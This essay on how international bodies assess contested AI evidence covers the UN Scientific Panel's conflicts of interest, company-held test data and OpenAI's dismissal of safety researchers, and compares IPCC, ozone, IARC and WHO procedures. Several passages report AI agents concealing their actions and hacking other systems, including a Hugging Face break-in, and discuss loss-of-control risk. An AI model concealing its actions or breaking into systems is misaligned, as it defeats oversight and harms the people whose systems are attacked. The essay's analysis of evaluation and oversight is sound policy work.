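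Tucker and colleagues are partly right to criticize the Panel's evidence. The Panel warned that companies largely design their own safety tests, then relied on what they call "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence" without explaining how it corrected for this. However, one of their examples is the doubling time for the length of tasks that agents can complete, and the Panel's chart of that trend uses data from METR. METR is much more independent than a developer, though it depends on companies for access. A university with its own frontier model would be more independent still, but no university has one.

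The critics have interests as well. Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel, and Tech Policy Press, which published the article, has received grants from the Omidyar Network. Both facts appear at the end of the article. They are a reason to check its claims. Anybody can check the main one on the last page of the Panel's report, which lists the donors without amounts.

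The allegations grew more serious in September. Ahmed (2026) alleged in the British newspaper Byline Times that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The article, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, also reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

Acknowledging a conflict of interest does not mean admitting that anything in the Panel's work is wrong. A draft policy for the UN's new panel on chemicals, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), defines a conflict as a current interest that "could" significantly impair a person's objectivity or create an unfair advantage. To show that an interest actually did so, someone would have to find its effect on a conclusion.

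The Panel's brief on OpenAI, published four days before Ahmed's article, is the obvious place to look for donor influence. If the donors wanted to protect their companies, the brief did little to help. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the press release for the brief, the Panel stated that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that current training methods can lead agents to conceal their actions. But the brief would suit donors who mainly wanted governments to worry about loss of control. The text is compatible with either motive, or with no influence at all, so only the amounts and conditions of the donations, and the recusals, could show which is more likely.

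The Panel has a practical reason to publish its members' declarations of interest even if every member is beyond reproach. InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest*, which covers study panels of the world's science academies, warns that allegations of conflict can undermine the reports of fully competent panels. Tucker and colleagues want the Panel to publish itemised declarations, set up a standing committee with rules on recusal, and have donors pay into a common pool so that no government's money is tied to a particular piece of work. The Panel could publish declarations before its next report in May 2027 without waiting for the Assembly to change the resolution.

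The UN has its own stake because its agencies compete for mandates and money. Oweke writes that governments did not want to put the Panel's secretariat in the UN's digital technology office. That office coordinates the secretariat anyway, although the UN says the office does not direct the scientific work. The UN is less cautious about industry outside the Panel. In July it and the International Telecommunication Union convened a separate body, the AI for Good Global Commission, whose members include the chief executive of Amazon and a co-founder of Anthropic, according to Common Dreams.

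### Evidence that outsiders cannot see

Even a perfectly independent panel would have a problem, because companies own most of the evidence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that the law requires some disclosures but that government experts "primarily receive the testing data that developers choose to share". Some methods of looking for hidden dangerous behaviour also need access to a model's internal workings, which companies rarely give anyone.

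A body should consider who selected the evidence as well as what it shows. Suppose a dangerous model fails 30% of a set of safety tests and a safe model fails 2%. A company runs twenty tests and publishes five that its model passed. Even the dangerous model would almost certainly pass at least five of the twenty, so a regulator learns almost nothing from these results. If the regulator had picked the same five tests at random, five passes would be about 5.4 times as likely from the safe model as from the dangerous one (0.98⁵ / 0.70⁵). Passes on all twenty tests would be more than 800 times as likely from the safe model.

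| Route to the evidence | Who chooses what to examine | What other countries learn |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access for outside evaluators | Mostly the company | A report that the company may redact |
| Testing by a national institute | The institute, using models that the company supplies | Whatever the institute publishes |
| Incident reporting | Whoever notices the incident and reports it | Entries in public databases, which have gaps |
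| EU powers over general-purpose models | The European Commission | The decision, perhaps without the data |
| US testing before release | The US government and the companies, on unpublished terms | Very little |

Voluntary access has produced some of the best evidence so far, including METR's investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic. But a company can end that access, so evaluators who want to return have a reason to soften their criticism, even if nobody pays them.

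National institutes can design their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute could run its cyber tests with the models' safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. But few countries have such an institute, and these institutes work for governments that may also want AI companies to invest. In July, eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’* (2026) reported that US officials were still negotiating for access to models from Google, xAI and Microsoft before release.

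Unlike the other routes, incident reports can come from the victim, who may report what the developer would rather not. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in before OpenAI acknowledged that its test was responsible. But an incident that stays inside a company has no outside victim to report it, and the developer of an open model may never learn how people use it. The EU has postponed its requirements for providers of high-risk systems, including the reporting of serious incidents, to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

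The EU has the strongest legal powers in the table. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month, after both disclosed that their agents had hacked other systems. *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that some lawyers argue the law's research exemption covers the tests in which such incidents occur. If they are right, the Commission can inspect a model on sale but not the experiments in which it first misbehaved. The law also protects trade secrets, so a government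 in Africa or Asia may learn that the Commission was satisfied but not why.

Governments withhold evidence too. An American executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. That month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed offline for 18 days, by Tucker and colleagues' count. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). There may be good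 reasons to keep the details of a dangerous test secret, but there seems to be less reason to hide the criteria for passing, and without them a foreign regulator can't tell whether an American approval means anything.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

All these routes depend partly on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how the communication with METR was done, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. The Associated Press gives both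 accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The accounts conflict about the motive but perhaps less about the events. An employee can break a confidentiality rule while discussing a real safety problem with an evaluator the company invited in. To find out what happened, an outsider would need to read the policy and the messages, and to know how OpenAI had treated other people who shared similar information. OpenAI has that evidence, but it also has an interest in looking like a careful employer, while the three researchers have an interest in showing that they lost their jobs for doing their work properly.

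In a letter, the researchers said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If employees believe that talking to an evaluator could get them fired, they will say less, whoever is right and whatever OpenAI intended. Evaluators' later reports could then look more reassuring even though nothing inside the company had become safer. Evaluators could guard against this by publishing how many employees they asked to interview, how many agreed, and whether a manager was in the room.

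### A rule for claims that no outsider can check

An international body can limit how much weight it gives to claims based on hidden evidence, but it can't ignore them all without losing much of what anyone knows about frontier models.

1. Ask the source how an outsider could check the claim, and by what date. If there is a way, use it and stop here.
2. If there is none, ask whether the source would probably have said the same thing had the claim been false. A claim that serves the source may multiply the odds by at most 1.5, which takes a 50% belief to 60%. A claim that clearly costs the source something may multiply them by up to 3, which takes 50% to 75%.
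3. Apply the multiplier once for each body of hidden evidence, however many speakers, reports and news articles repeat it.
4. Name the source whenever the claim appears, say who has seen the evidence, and drop the claim after six months if nobody outside has checked it.

The two limits are judgement calls, and a cautious body might choose lower ones. It should fix them before it hears the claims, so that it can't be more generous to speakers it already likes. The limits apply both to companies and to governments that cite classified tests, and to warnings as well as reassurances.

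Suppose a company says that unpublished tests show its safeguards would stop a novice from getting help with a biological weapon. A delegation that was 50% confident in the safeguards should move to no more than 60%. It should go higher only if someone other than the company chooses the tests. If a national institute then picks five tests and the safeguards pass them all, the failure rates in the earlier example imply that the odds rise from 1.5 to 1 to about 8 to 1, or 89%.

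The rule doesn't help a delegate judge the dismissals. OpenAI and the researchers each give an account that serves their own interests, so the two multipliers cancel out. OpenAI could change that by letting someone both sides accept read the investigation and publish a conclusion.

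## How have other international bodies settled scientific disputes?

Experts gave governments conflicting advice on climate change, the ozone layer, cancer and infectious disease long before they did so on AI. The international bodies that advise on those subjects have made enough judgements for outsiders to see which procedures worked. AI negotiators may learn more from these bodies' failures than from their successes, because in several cases someone pointed out the problem in time but the procedure let others ignore it.

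### How the climate panel writes a report

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has assessed climate research since 1988. Like the Scientific Panel, it does no research of its own, but it gives governments a much larger role in the work. Its procedures set out the steps (IPCC, 2013).

1. Experts draft an outline at a scoping meeting, and governments decide whether to commission the report.
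2. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and a bureau that governments elect chooses among them. It looks for a range of scientific views and regions, and for a mix of newcomers and people who have done the job before. For the seventh assessment, now under way, the bureau chose 664 experts from 3,771 nominees, according to the IPCC.
3. The authors write a draft, and outside experts normally have eight weeks to comment. Governments and experts then comment on a second draft.
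4. Two to four review editors per chapter, who took no part in writing it, check that the authors have dealt with the comments.
5. Government delegates approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line. They only "accept" the full report, which means they find it comprehensive, objective and balanced without having debated its wording, as the IPCC (2024) explains in a factsheet.

IPCC authors must describe rival views that have significant scientific support, so a report should show where experts disagree. But few ministers read the chapters. The summaries are the most widely circulated IPCC products, according to the book chapter *The Politics of Approval*, and ministers use sentences from them in speeches.

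Line-by-line approval has a great advantage, because a government can't easily dismiss a sentence its own delegate approved, but it also leads to political bargaining over the text. A committee of the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC at the request of the UN and the IPCC itself. The review, *Climate change assessments* (2010), reports that approval sessions last several days and commonly end with an all-night meeting, so large delegations and people who can go without sleep may have the most influence. IPCC authors can reject a change that contradicts their report, though this is awkward when the government asking for it is their employer.

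A Dutch government agency found that one summary in the 2007 IPCC assessment concentrated more on the harms of climate change than the chapters it summarized did. Governments had agreed to that emphasis, though people usually worry that they will water down the science.

The process is also slow. An assessment cycle takes six to seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and governments can stall the next one. In November 2025 they again failed to agree on a timeline for the seventh assessment. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025) reports that many governments wanted the main reports in time for a 2028 review of progress under the Paris Agreement, while others wanted more time to study the drafts. Both sides said they were defending the interests of developing countries.

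### The glacier that was supposed to vanish by 2035

The IPCC's 2007 assessment gave a "very high" likelihood that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035, or sooner, if warming continued at its current rate. This claim came from a report by the environmental organisation WWF and was badly wrong.

The IPCC keeps every review comment, so the InterAcademy Council could reconstruct how the section on Himalayan glaciers was reviewed. Six experts reviewed the first draft and none objected. On the second draft, one reviewer noticed that the section had the glaciers disappearing by 2035, while the next sentence had them shrinking to 100,000 square kilometres by the same year. Another pointed to research suggesting that some large glaciers in the region were growing. The authors replied that they had been unable to get the papers, and did not change the text. India's government, commenting on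 the summary, called the conclusion "very drastic" and asked for a supporting reference or a deletion.

A poorly supported claim about how fast Himalayan glaciers would disappear stayed out of the Summary for Policymakers of the IPCC's 2007 report, but remained in the chapter and the technical summary for almost three years. In January 2010 the IPCC (2010) expressed regret that its standards of evidence had not been properly applied. It stood by its broader conclusion that glaciers were losing mass and would lose it faster.

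The review process had therefore caught the error. But the drafts of that assessment drew 90,000 comments, and nothing required anyone to treat the comments about this error as more urgent than a minor correction. The InterAcademy Council recommended that review editors pick out the most significant objections and that authors answer those in detail. It also recommended a small executive committee that could correct mistakes between annual meetings. The IPCC now has such a committee and a written protocol for handling possible errors.

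### What "likely" means, and what readers think it means

Calibrated language means terms such as "likely" or "high confidence" that a report ties to defined probabilities or grades of evidence. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the IPCC's version.

Authors first grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high. Confidence has five levels, from "very low" to "very high", and rises with both grades. Where evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors report the two grades and assign no confidence level. They must also include a "traceable account" in the chapter, showing how they got from the studies to the grade.

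Confidence is separate from probability. A person can be very confident that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, but have very little confidence in a forecaster's estimate of a 50% chance that AGI will arrive by 2050. When authors can estimate a probability, they use a likelihood term. "Likely" means 66–100% and "virtually certain" means 99–100%. "About as likely as not" means 33–66%, and authors should not use it to say that they don't know.

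*Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (2009) tested whether readers understand these terms. Budescu, Broomell and Por showed 223 volunteers 13 sentences adapted from the 2007 report and asked what probability each term was meant to convey. Some volunteers saw only the words, some could also look up the official definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range printed beside each term. The table gives the median answers, with the first two groups combined.

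| Term | What the IPCC means | Median answer, words only in the sentence | Median answer, range beside the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 90–100% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 33% | 17% |

Readers took the IPCC's probability terms to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. A quarter of them took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Without numbers in the text, the typical reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely", and took "very unlikely", which the IPCC defines as less than one in ten, to mean one in three. Some of those sentences contained double negatives, such as a trend being "very unlikely" not to continue, which probably added to the confusion. Being able to look up the definitions made little difference. Printing the range in the sentence helped more, cutting the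 share of answers outside the IPCC's definition from 53% to 41%.

A later study of 10,000 people in 24 countries found a similar problem. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% interpreted the IPCC's probability terms as the IPCC intends, and 40% did so when they had the numbers.

Careful wording can also make a weak statement look strong. The InterAcademy Council found that some authors in the 2007 assessment had attached "high confidence" to claims too vague to refute. Budescu and colleagues note that two readers can disagree about a forecast that a "large abrupt" change in ocean circulation is "very unlikely", either because they understand "very unlikely" differently or because they have different ideas of what counts as large and abrupt. Using percentages resolves only the first kind of disagreement.

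Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn authors that groups tend to converge on a view and then become overconfident in it. They suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. Any committee could adopt this practice immediately at no cost.

### Ice sheets and the trouble with consensus

*The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued, in a criticism of the IPCC, that a report limited to what its authors agree on may leave out the outcomes that matter most. Its main example was sea level.

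The 2007 summary projected that the sea would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. That range excluded any acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and West Antarctica, because the models could not represent it. West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres. In passages quoted by Grist, Oppenheimer and colleagues acknowledge that the summary mentioned a possible larger contribution from the ice sheets. But the summary's upper figure was lower than the previous report's. Anyone who compared only the numbers would have concluded that the danger had shrunk, even though scientists had just discovered how little they could learn about ice sheets from their models.

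*A closer look at the IPCC report*, a letter published in January 2008, accused Oppenheimer and colleagues of several misleading statements. Although the IPCC had disclosed the exclusion, an engineer designing a sea wall needs a number, and the one in the summary left out the part of sea-level rise that could overtop the wall.

The problem predates 2007. In *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023) found that the first three IPCC assessments also left rapid ice loss out of their projection tables. Those reports treated it as improbable. Kopp and colleagues argue that it was ambiguous, meaning that experts looking at the same facts could not agree on a probability. Planners would need a different sea wall for an unlikely risk than for one whose likelihood is unknown.

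The IPCC's 1996 projection of sea-level rise was only slightly too low. It projected almost 8 centimetres over the next 30 years, and the actual figure was 9, according to Tulane University's *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on*. However, the IPCC had underestimated the contribution from ice sheets by more than 2 centimetres, so its estimates of other contributions must have been roughly 1 centimetre too high. The projection was good partly because these errors cancelled, and they may not cancel next time. The review *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (2018) found that, for high emissions, most projections from individual studies exceeded the IPCC's upper estimates. This is consistent with the IPCC being cautious, though dramatic results may also be easier to publish.

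For its sixth assessment, in 2021, the IPCC used a better approach. It took probability distributions for sea-level rise from four methods, including structured expert judgement, and reported how far apart they were instead of averaging them. Suppose the middle 66% of one method's distribution runs from 0.6 to 1.0 metres, and the middle 66% of another's runs from 0.7 to 1.6 metres. The combined range is then 0.6 to 1.6 metres, and under either method there is at least a 66% chance that the true value lies inside it. Averaging the end points would have given about 0.65 to 1.3 metres and cut off the top of the higher estimate. The IPCC based its main range on the methods in which it had medium confidence, and gave a wider range that also included those in which it had low confidence.

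The IPCC also described an extreme case in words. RealClimate's *Sea level in the IPCC 6th assessment report (AR6)* quotes it as saying that a sea level rise approaching two metres by 2100 "cannot be ruled out" under very high emissions. The IPCC calls this a low-likelihood, high-impact storyline, which the Met Office's *Past and future sea level rise* describes as a possible future whose probability is low or not well known. The phrase "cannot be ruled out" is easy to misuse because it applies to nearly everything, but the IPCC justified it by naming the physical processes that could produce such a rise, which other scientists can study.

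### Ozone: three panels and a timetable

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Its members must review the limits at least every four years and convene expert panels before each review.

The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer now has three assessment panels. One assesses the ozone layer, another the effects of extra ultraviolet light on people, crops and wildlife, and the third technology and costs. The technology panel includes engineers from companies that make or use ozone-depleting chemicals, because they know whether a substitute works in a real refrigerator. This division keeps a dispute about one question from reopening the others. A company that thinks a substitute is too expensive has to argue that in the technology panel, where it will face people who sell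 the substitute and will gain nothing by casting doubt on atmospheric chemistry.

Governments can act on the panels' findings quickly. They can speed up cuts in a chemical the treaty already covers by adopting an "adjustment", which needs a two-thirds vote if consensus fails and binds every member without new ratification. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. The original treaty was too weak, requiring rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. As evidence and substitutes arrived, governments agreed in 1990 to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

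It helped that everyone measured ozone-depleting chemicals in the same unit. The Montreal Protocol multiplies the tonnage of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, which is 1 for CFC-11 and 0.6 for CFC-115, so five tonnes of CFC-115 count as three tonnes of CFC-11.

The science was less impressive before the treaty than after it. According to the extracts in Grist, nearly all early models left out chemical reactions that turned out to be essential, because most researchers had discounted them. Some scientists were concerned, but assessors generally played the problem down until 1985, when researchers reported a huge seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica that the models had not predicted. Assessors made much the same mistake with ice sheets. In both cases, they measured uncertainty by how much the models disagreed, which cannot account for a process missing from all of them.

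The treaty also created a new problem, since some of the substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases. Governments did not agree to cut those until 2016.

Violations of the Montreal Protocol were hard to hide because scientists could measure the banned gases in the air, without permission to inspect factories. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers used data from monitoring stations to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

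### Glyphosate and aspartame

Expert bodies sometimes contradict each other in public. The best-known cases are between the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization (WHO), and the bodies that regulate or advise on food.

| Substance | Body | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Glyphosate, a weedkiller | IARC, 2015 | Probably carcinogenic to humans |
| Glyphosate | European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 2015 | Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard |
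| Glyphosate | Joint WHO and UN food agency meeting on pesticide residues, 2016 | Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk through diet |
| Aspartame, a sweetener | IARC, 2023 | Possibly carcinogenic to humans |
| Aspartame | Joint WHO and UN food agency committee on additives, 2023 | Up to 40 mg a day per kilogram of body weight remains acceptable |

The usual explanation is the difference between hazard and risk. A hazard is something that can cause harm under some conditions, while risk also depends on how much people are exposed to it. IARC assesses hazard, and its categories rank the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger. It puts tobacco smoke and processed meat in the same top category because the evidence that each causes cancer is convincing. Smoking makes lung cancer at least fifteen times as likely, while eating 50 grams of processed meat a day raises the chance of bowel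 cancer by about 18%.

This explanation works well for aspartame. IARC found limited evidence of a link to liver cancer, and the additives committee assessed how much a person could safely consume. Its limit of 40 milligrams per kilogram of body weight allows a 70-kilogram adult 2,800 milligrams a day. A can of diet drink contains 200 to 300 milligrams, so that adult would have to drink more than nine cans a day to exceed the limit. The two bodies announced their findings together, so journalists received the safe limit on the same day as the alarming cancer classification.

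The distinction between hazard and risk explains only part of the disagreement over glyphosate. The joint meeting on residues assessed dietary risk, but EFSA's verdict, like IARC's, was about hazard, and the two agencies reached opposite conclusions. Much of their disagreement came from the choice of studies. IARC uses only publicly available evidence, and it gave weight to studies of commercial weedkillers, which mix glyphosate with other ingredients. EFSA concentrated on glyphosate itself and also used unpublished studies that manufacturers had submitted, as European law requires.

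Neither rule is obviously right. Outsiders can check a public study, but academic experiments are often small, and journals favour positive results. Company studies usually follow strict laboratory standards, but the company wants a particular answer. In 2019 the agricultural economist Charles Benbrook compared the tests for genetic damage used by IARC with those used by the American regulator, which had also cleared glyphosate. About 70% of the mostly published tests in IARC's review were positive, against about 1% of the mostly unpublished company tests the regulator relied on. Benbrook had worked as an expert witness for people suing over glyphosate, but a gap that wide still suggests that the choice of studies did much to determine the verdict.

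In 2019 an EU court ruled that the European Food Safety Authority could not keep the company studies on glyphosate's cancer risk confidential. The public gained a right to see them more than three years after the agency had used them.

### Airborne COVID-19 and the standard of proof

On 28 March 2020, WHO posted on Twitter, "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." Its experts believed that the virus spread mainly through droplets, which fall within a metre or two, and through touch. If so, people should keep their distance, wash their hands and disinfect surfaces. But if the virus also floats in tiny particles, as smoke does, ventilation matters a great deal and staying two metres apart indoors may not be enough.

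There was already reason to doubt the claim. On 10 March, 61 people had attended a choir practice in Washington state, and 53 of them fell ill, including the person who probably brought the virus. That is hard to explain by droplets alone. In July, the aerosol scientists Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an appeal, supported by 239 scientists, for health authorities to recognise airborne spread. WHO then accepted that it could not rule this out in crowded, badly ventilated rooms, but it did not clearly include airborne spread in its public advice until 2021.

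WHO's advisers on infection control had wanted direct proof of airborne spread, but the evidence came from outbreaks, physics and animal experiments. Nobody had proved to the same standard that large droplets were the main route, yet WHO treated that hypothesis as the default and placed the entire burden of proof on the other. In hospitals, the word "airborne" also triggers rules about respirators and special rooms. Respirators were very scarce that spring, so the factual question of how the disease spread became mixed with concerns about supplies.

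No one can say how many infections earlier advice on ventilation would have prevented. Soumya Swaminathan, WHO's chief scientist at the time, later said that the organisation should have acknowledged airborne spread much sooner. WHO could have written in April 2020 that the route was uncertain and that opening a window was cheap. (How far uncertainty justifies action in general is the question of precaution.)

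Some critics blamed the way medicine ranks evidence. WHO's guidelines use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation).

1. Evidence from randomised trials starts at "high" certainty, and evidence from observation starts at "low".
2. Reviewers lower the grade for flaws in the studies, inconsistent results, indirect evidence (such as a trial in different patients), imprecise estimates, or signs that unwelcome results went unpublished.
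3. They can raise it if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect.
4. The result is high, moderate, low or very low certainty. Reviewers then decide separately whether to make a strong or a conditional recommendation, which also depends on harms, costs and what people value.

GRADE suits questions such as whether a drug works, but it suits the choir case badly, since no ethics board would let researchers randomly assign people to sing with an infected person. Still, the fourth step allows a body to give advice when the evidence is weak. In June 2020 a review for WHO found that masks might greatly reduce infection but rated the evidence as low certainty, and WHO began advising wider use of masks that month. WHO took much longer to reach an answer on airborne spread, where it had asked what was proven rather than, as with masks,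 what people should do.

### What carries over to AI

The ozone treaty's timetable is far too slow for AI, but its legal mechanism is promising. If the length of task that AI agents can complete kept doubling every 4.6 months, it would grow more than a thousandfold in four years. An AI agreement could put its test thresholds in an annex and let governments adjust them by vote every few months, without another ratification. However, AI negotiators lack the common unit that ozone negotiators had. Governments might need to replace a threshold set in points on a capability index, or in hours of human work, before they needed to tighten it, so the agreement would have to let them change the measure as well as the number.

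Splitting the work between panels should also help, because company engineers could advise on safeguards in a technology panel without voting on how dangerous frontier models are. The arrangement would be weaker than it was for ozone, where rival firms and open-air measurements kept everyone fairly honest, because foreign scientists can't take similar measurements of an AI model running inside a company's data centre.

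IARC's rule of using only public evidence would exclude much of the best information about frontier models, while EFSA's 2015 practice would require the public to trust files it could not read. An AI assessment could give two verdicts on each contested claim, one based only on public evidence and one that also includes what companies have shown the assessors. The secrecy matters little if the verdicts agree, and if they differ, governments know which documents to ask for. The assessors should also label each finding as hazard or risk. Results from the AI Security Institute's cyber range, with safeguards off and no defenders, are evidence of a hazard. To assess the risk, a ministry also needs to know who can get access to the model and what obstacles they would face.

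Calibrated language is easy to adopt, provided that each sentence includes the numbers and defines the event precisely. "AI agents will likely do weeks of work soon" does neither. A usable version would read, "It is likely (66–100%) that by December 2027 an agent will succeed at half of a named set of software tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours." This is an example, not a forecast. On the evidence grid, many claims about frontier models would probably not rate as robust, because they depend on one company's data and robust evidence generally means several independent lines of evidence.

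GRADE only partly suits evidence about AI. The laboratory trial that tested whether AI helps novices with biology would start at high certainty because it was randomised. It would drop one level because its estimate ranged from a hindrance to a large benefit, and another because the models it tested are out of date, leaving it at low. That rating seems about right. But GRADE would also start the Hugging Face break-in at low because it is a single case, even though it proves that such a break-in is possible. Assessors should therefore give separate grades for whether something can happen and how often it does.

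Line-by-line approval probably wouldn't work for AI. It would take months, during which the evidence would change, and it would let governments that host the leading companies haggle over every sentence about those companies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed a lighter version in 2025, in which a council of 40 states could change the wording only by a two-thirds majority and could record dissent in footnotes. Governments would feel less bound by the result than by an IPCC summary, but they would get it before it was out of date.

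The easiest precaution against repeating WHO's mistake is to write down the rival claims side by side and require the same standard of proof for each. "Companies can keep their most capable agents under control" and "companies will lose control of them" are both predictions about systems nobody has built yet. Assessors who demand laboratory proof of either claim while accepting the other by default have chosen a side before looking at the evidence.

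## How do the two international AI assessments handle disagreement?

The two international assessments of AI, the Scientific Panel and the International AI Safety Report, leave their wording to experts, whereas the IPCC asks governments to approve its wording. The experts have to settle their disagreements or find a way to report them. The International AI Safety Report has a team of writers and a chair who is responsible for the result, while the Scientific Panel's 40 members, of 37 nationalities, have to reach agreement with one another.

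| | International AI Safety Report (February 2026) | Scientific Panel (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the authors | The British government chose the chair, who leads more than 30 writers | The Secretary-General proposed 40 members and the General Assembly appointed them |
| Who commented on drafts | Outside specialists, advisers whom governments nominated, companies and civil society | The members, with wider consultation to come later |
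| Who has the last word | The writers and the chair | The members, by "broad consensus" and without a veto |
| What evidence counts | Existing research | Existing research |
| How it states confidence | Ordinary words, scenarios and forecasts | Ordinary words and a list of gaps |
| How it records dissent | A general disclaimer | A general disclaimer, plus a statement from any member who refuses to sign |
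| How it corrects itself | New editions and shorter updates | New annual reports and thematic briefs |

### A chair with many advisers

Specialists read early drafts of each part of the second edition of the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A combined draft then went to 24 senior researchers, 18 companies, about 30 civil society organisations, and an advisory panel with nominees from 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The writers used the comments "where appropriate", so a government's nominee could object to a sentence but couldn't remove it.

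China nominated an adviser. The United States is not on the published list, which suggests that its government did not have a chance to comment on the draft. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, the American companies that build many of the frontier models, all reviewed it.

The choice of contributors gives some protection against a one-sided text. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, was one of the writers. The senior advisers included his co-author Arvind Narayanan; Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two computer scientists who have long warned that people could lose control of AI; and Daron Acemoglu, who made one of the lowest forecasts of its economic effect. But readers can't see what any of them objected to. The acknowledgements list the reviewers without their comments, and a disclaimer says the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any other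 contributor or any government.

Bengio and colleagues present the dispute over the pace of AI as a set of possible futures in which, by 2030, progress could slow or stop because data or energy runs short, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. They give no probabilities in the summary, but the edition also draws on scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. A negotiator can at least see what each side expects and why.

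Bengio and colleagues also give a figure in their opening pages that seems to contradict the Scientific Panel. They write that AI agents can "reliably" complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Five months later, the Panel wrote that agents would soon manage tasks of days or weeks. Most of the gap probably comes from the word "reliably", because the tasks an agent can complete with 80% success are several times shorter than those it can complete with 50% success. Neither passage gives the success rate, so a delegate who reads both could easily mistake a difference in definition for a dispute between scientists.

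The International AI Safety Report has labelled its sources more carefully than the Panel has. Its first edition used an asterisk to mark references published by AI companies and preprints in which at least half the authors worked for such companies. The Panel's July report marks none of its 386 references this way, though they include company blog posts and an article by the consultancy McKinsey as well as journal articles.

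### Three months, one retreat and 60 video calls

UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), sets the Panel's basic rules. It allows working groups and informal consultation with outside experts, and requires candidates to promise to take part in drafting and reviewing. It does not mention outside review, voting, dissent or corrections, so the members had to work out those procedures while writing.

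Bengio told the General Assembly on 19 June that the members had formed seven working groups, on subjects from the science of AI to human rights, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Members ranked the groups they wanted to join, and anyone could read another group's drafts and attend its meetings. An editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, met every week to make urgent decisions.

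The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says all this took three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings. Maria Ressa, the other co-chair, said at the launch on 1 July that the members wrote the text in about a month and a half (United Nations).

Three people from the United Nations University helped the Panel's members edit and draft the July report, and nine officials from UN bodies served as rapporteurs. The three answer to the Panel on content and to the university on administrative matters. In June, the British delegate asked how members and non-members divided the drafting, and whether the Panel would publish its method. The July report names the helpers and describes the process in two paragraphs, but doesn't show who wrote which parts.

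The Panel left wider consultation with outside experts for later. An outside reader might have caught some of the report's slips. According to the executive summary, "over 60%" of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the body of the report, the figure is roughly 60%, applies only to the United States, and is relative to 1940. The members also describe their agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", presumably meaning "unanimous".

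Small errors like these matter mainly because they show how a body corrects itself. The Panel promises to update its findings during the year, but its report page has no list of corrections. The International AI Safety Report issued two short updates in October and November 2025, between its first two editions. Such updates are good for adding new developments, but they don't show a minister who quoted the old text which sentence was wrong. Neither body seems to have anything like the IPCC's written protocol for errors.

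### A floor or a compromise?

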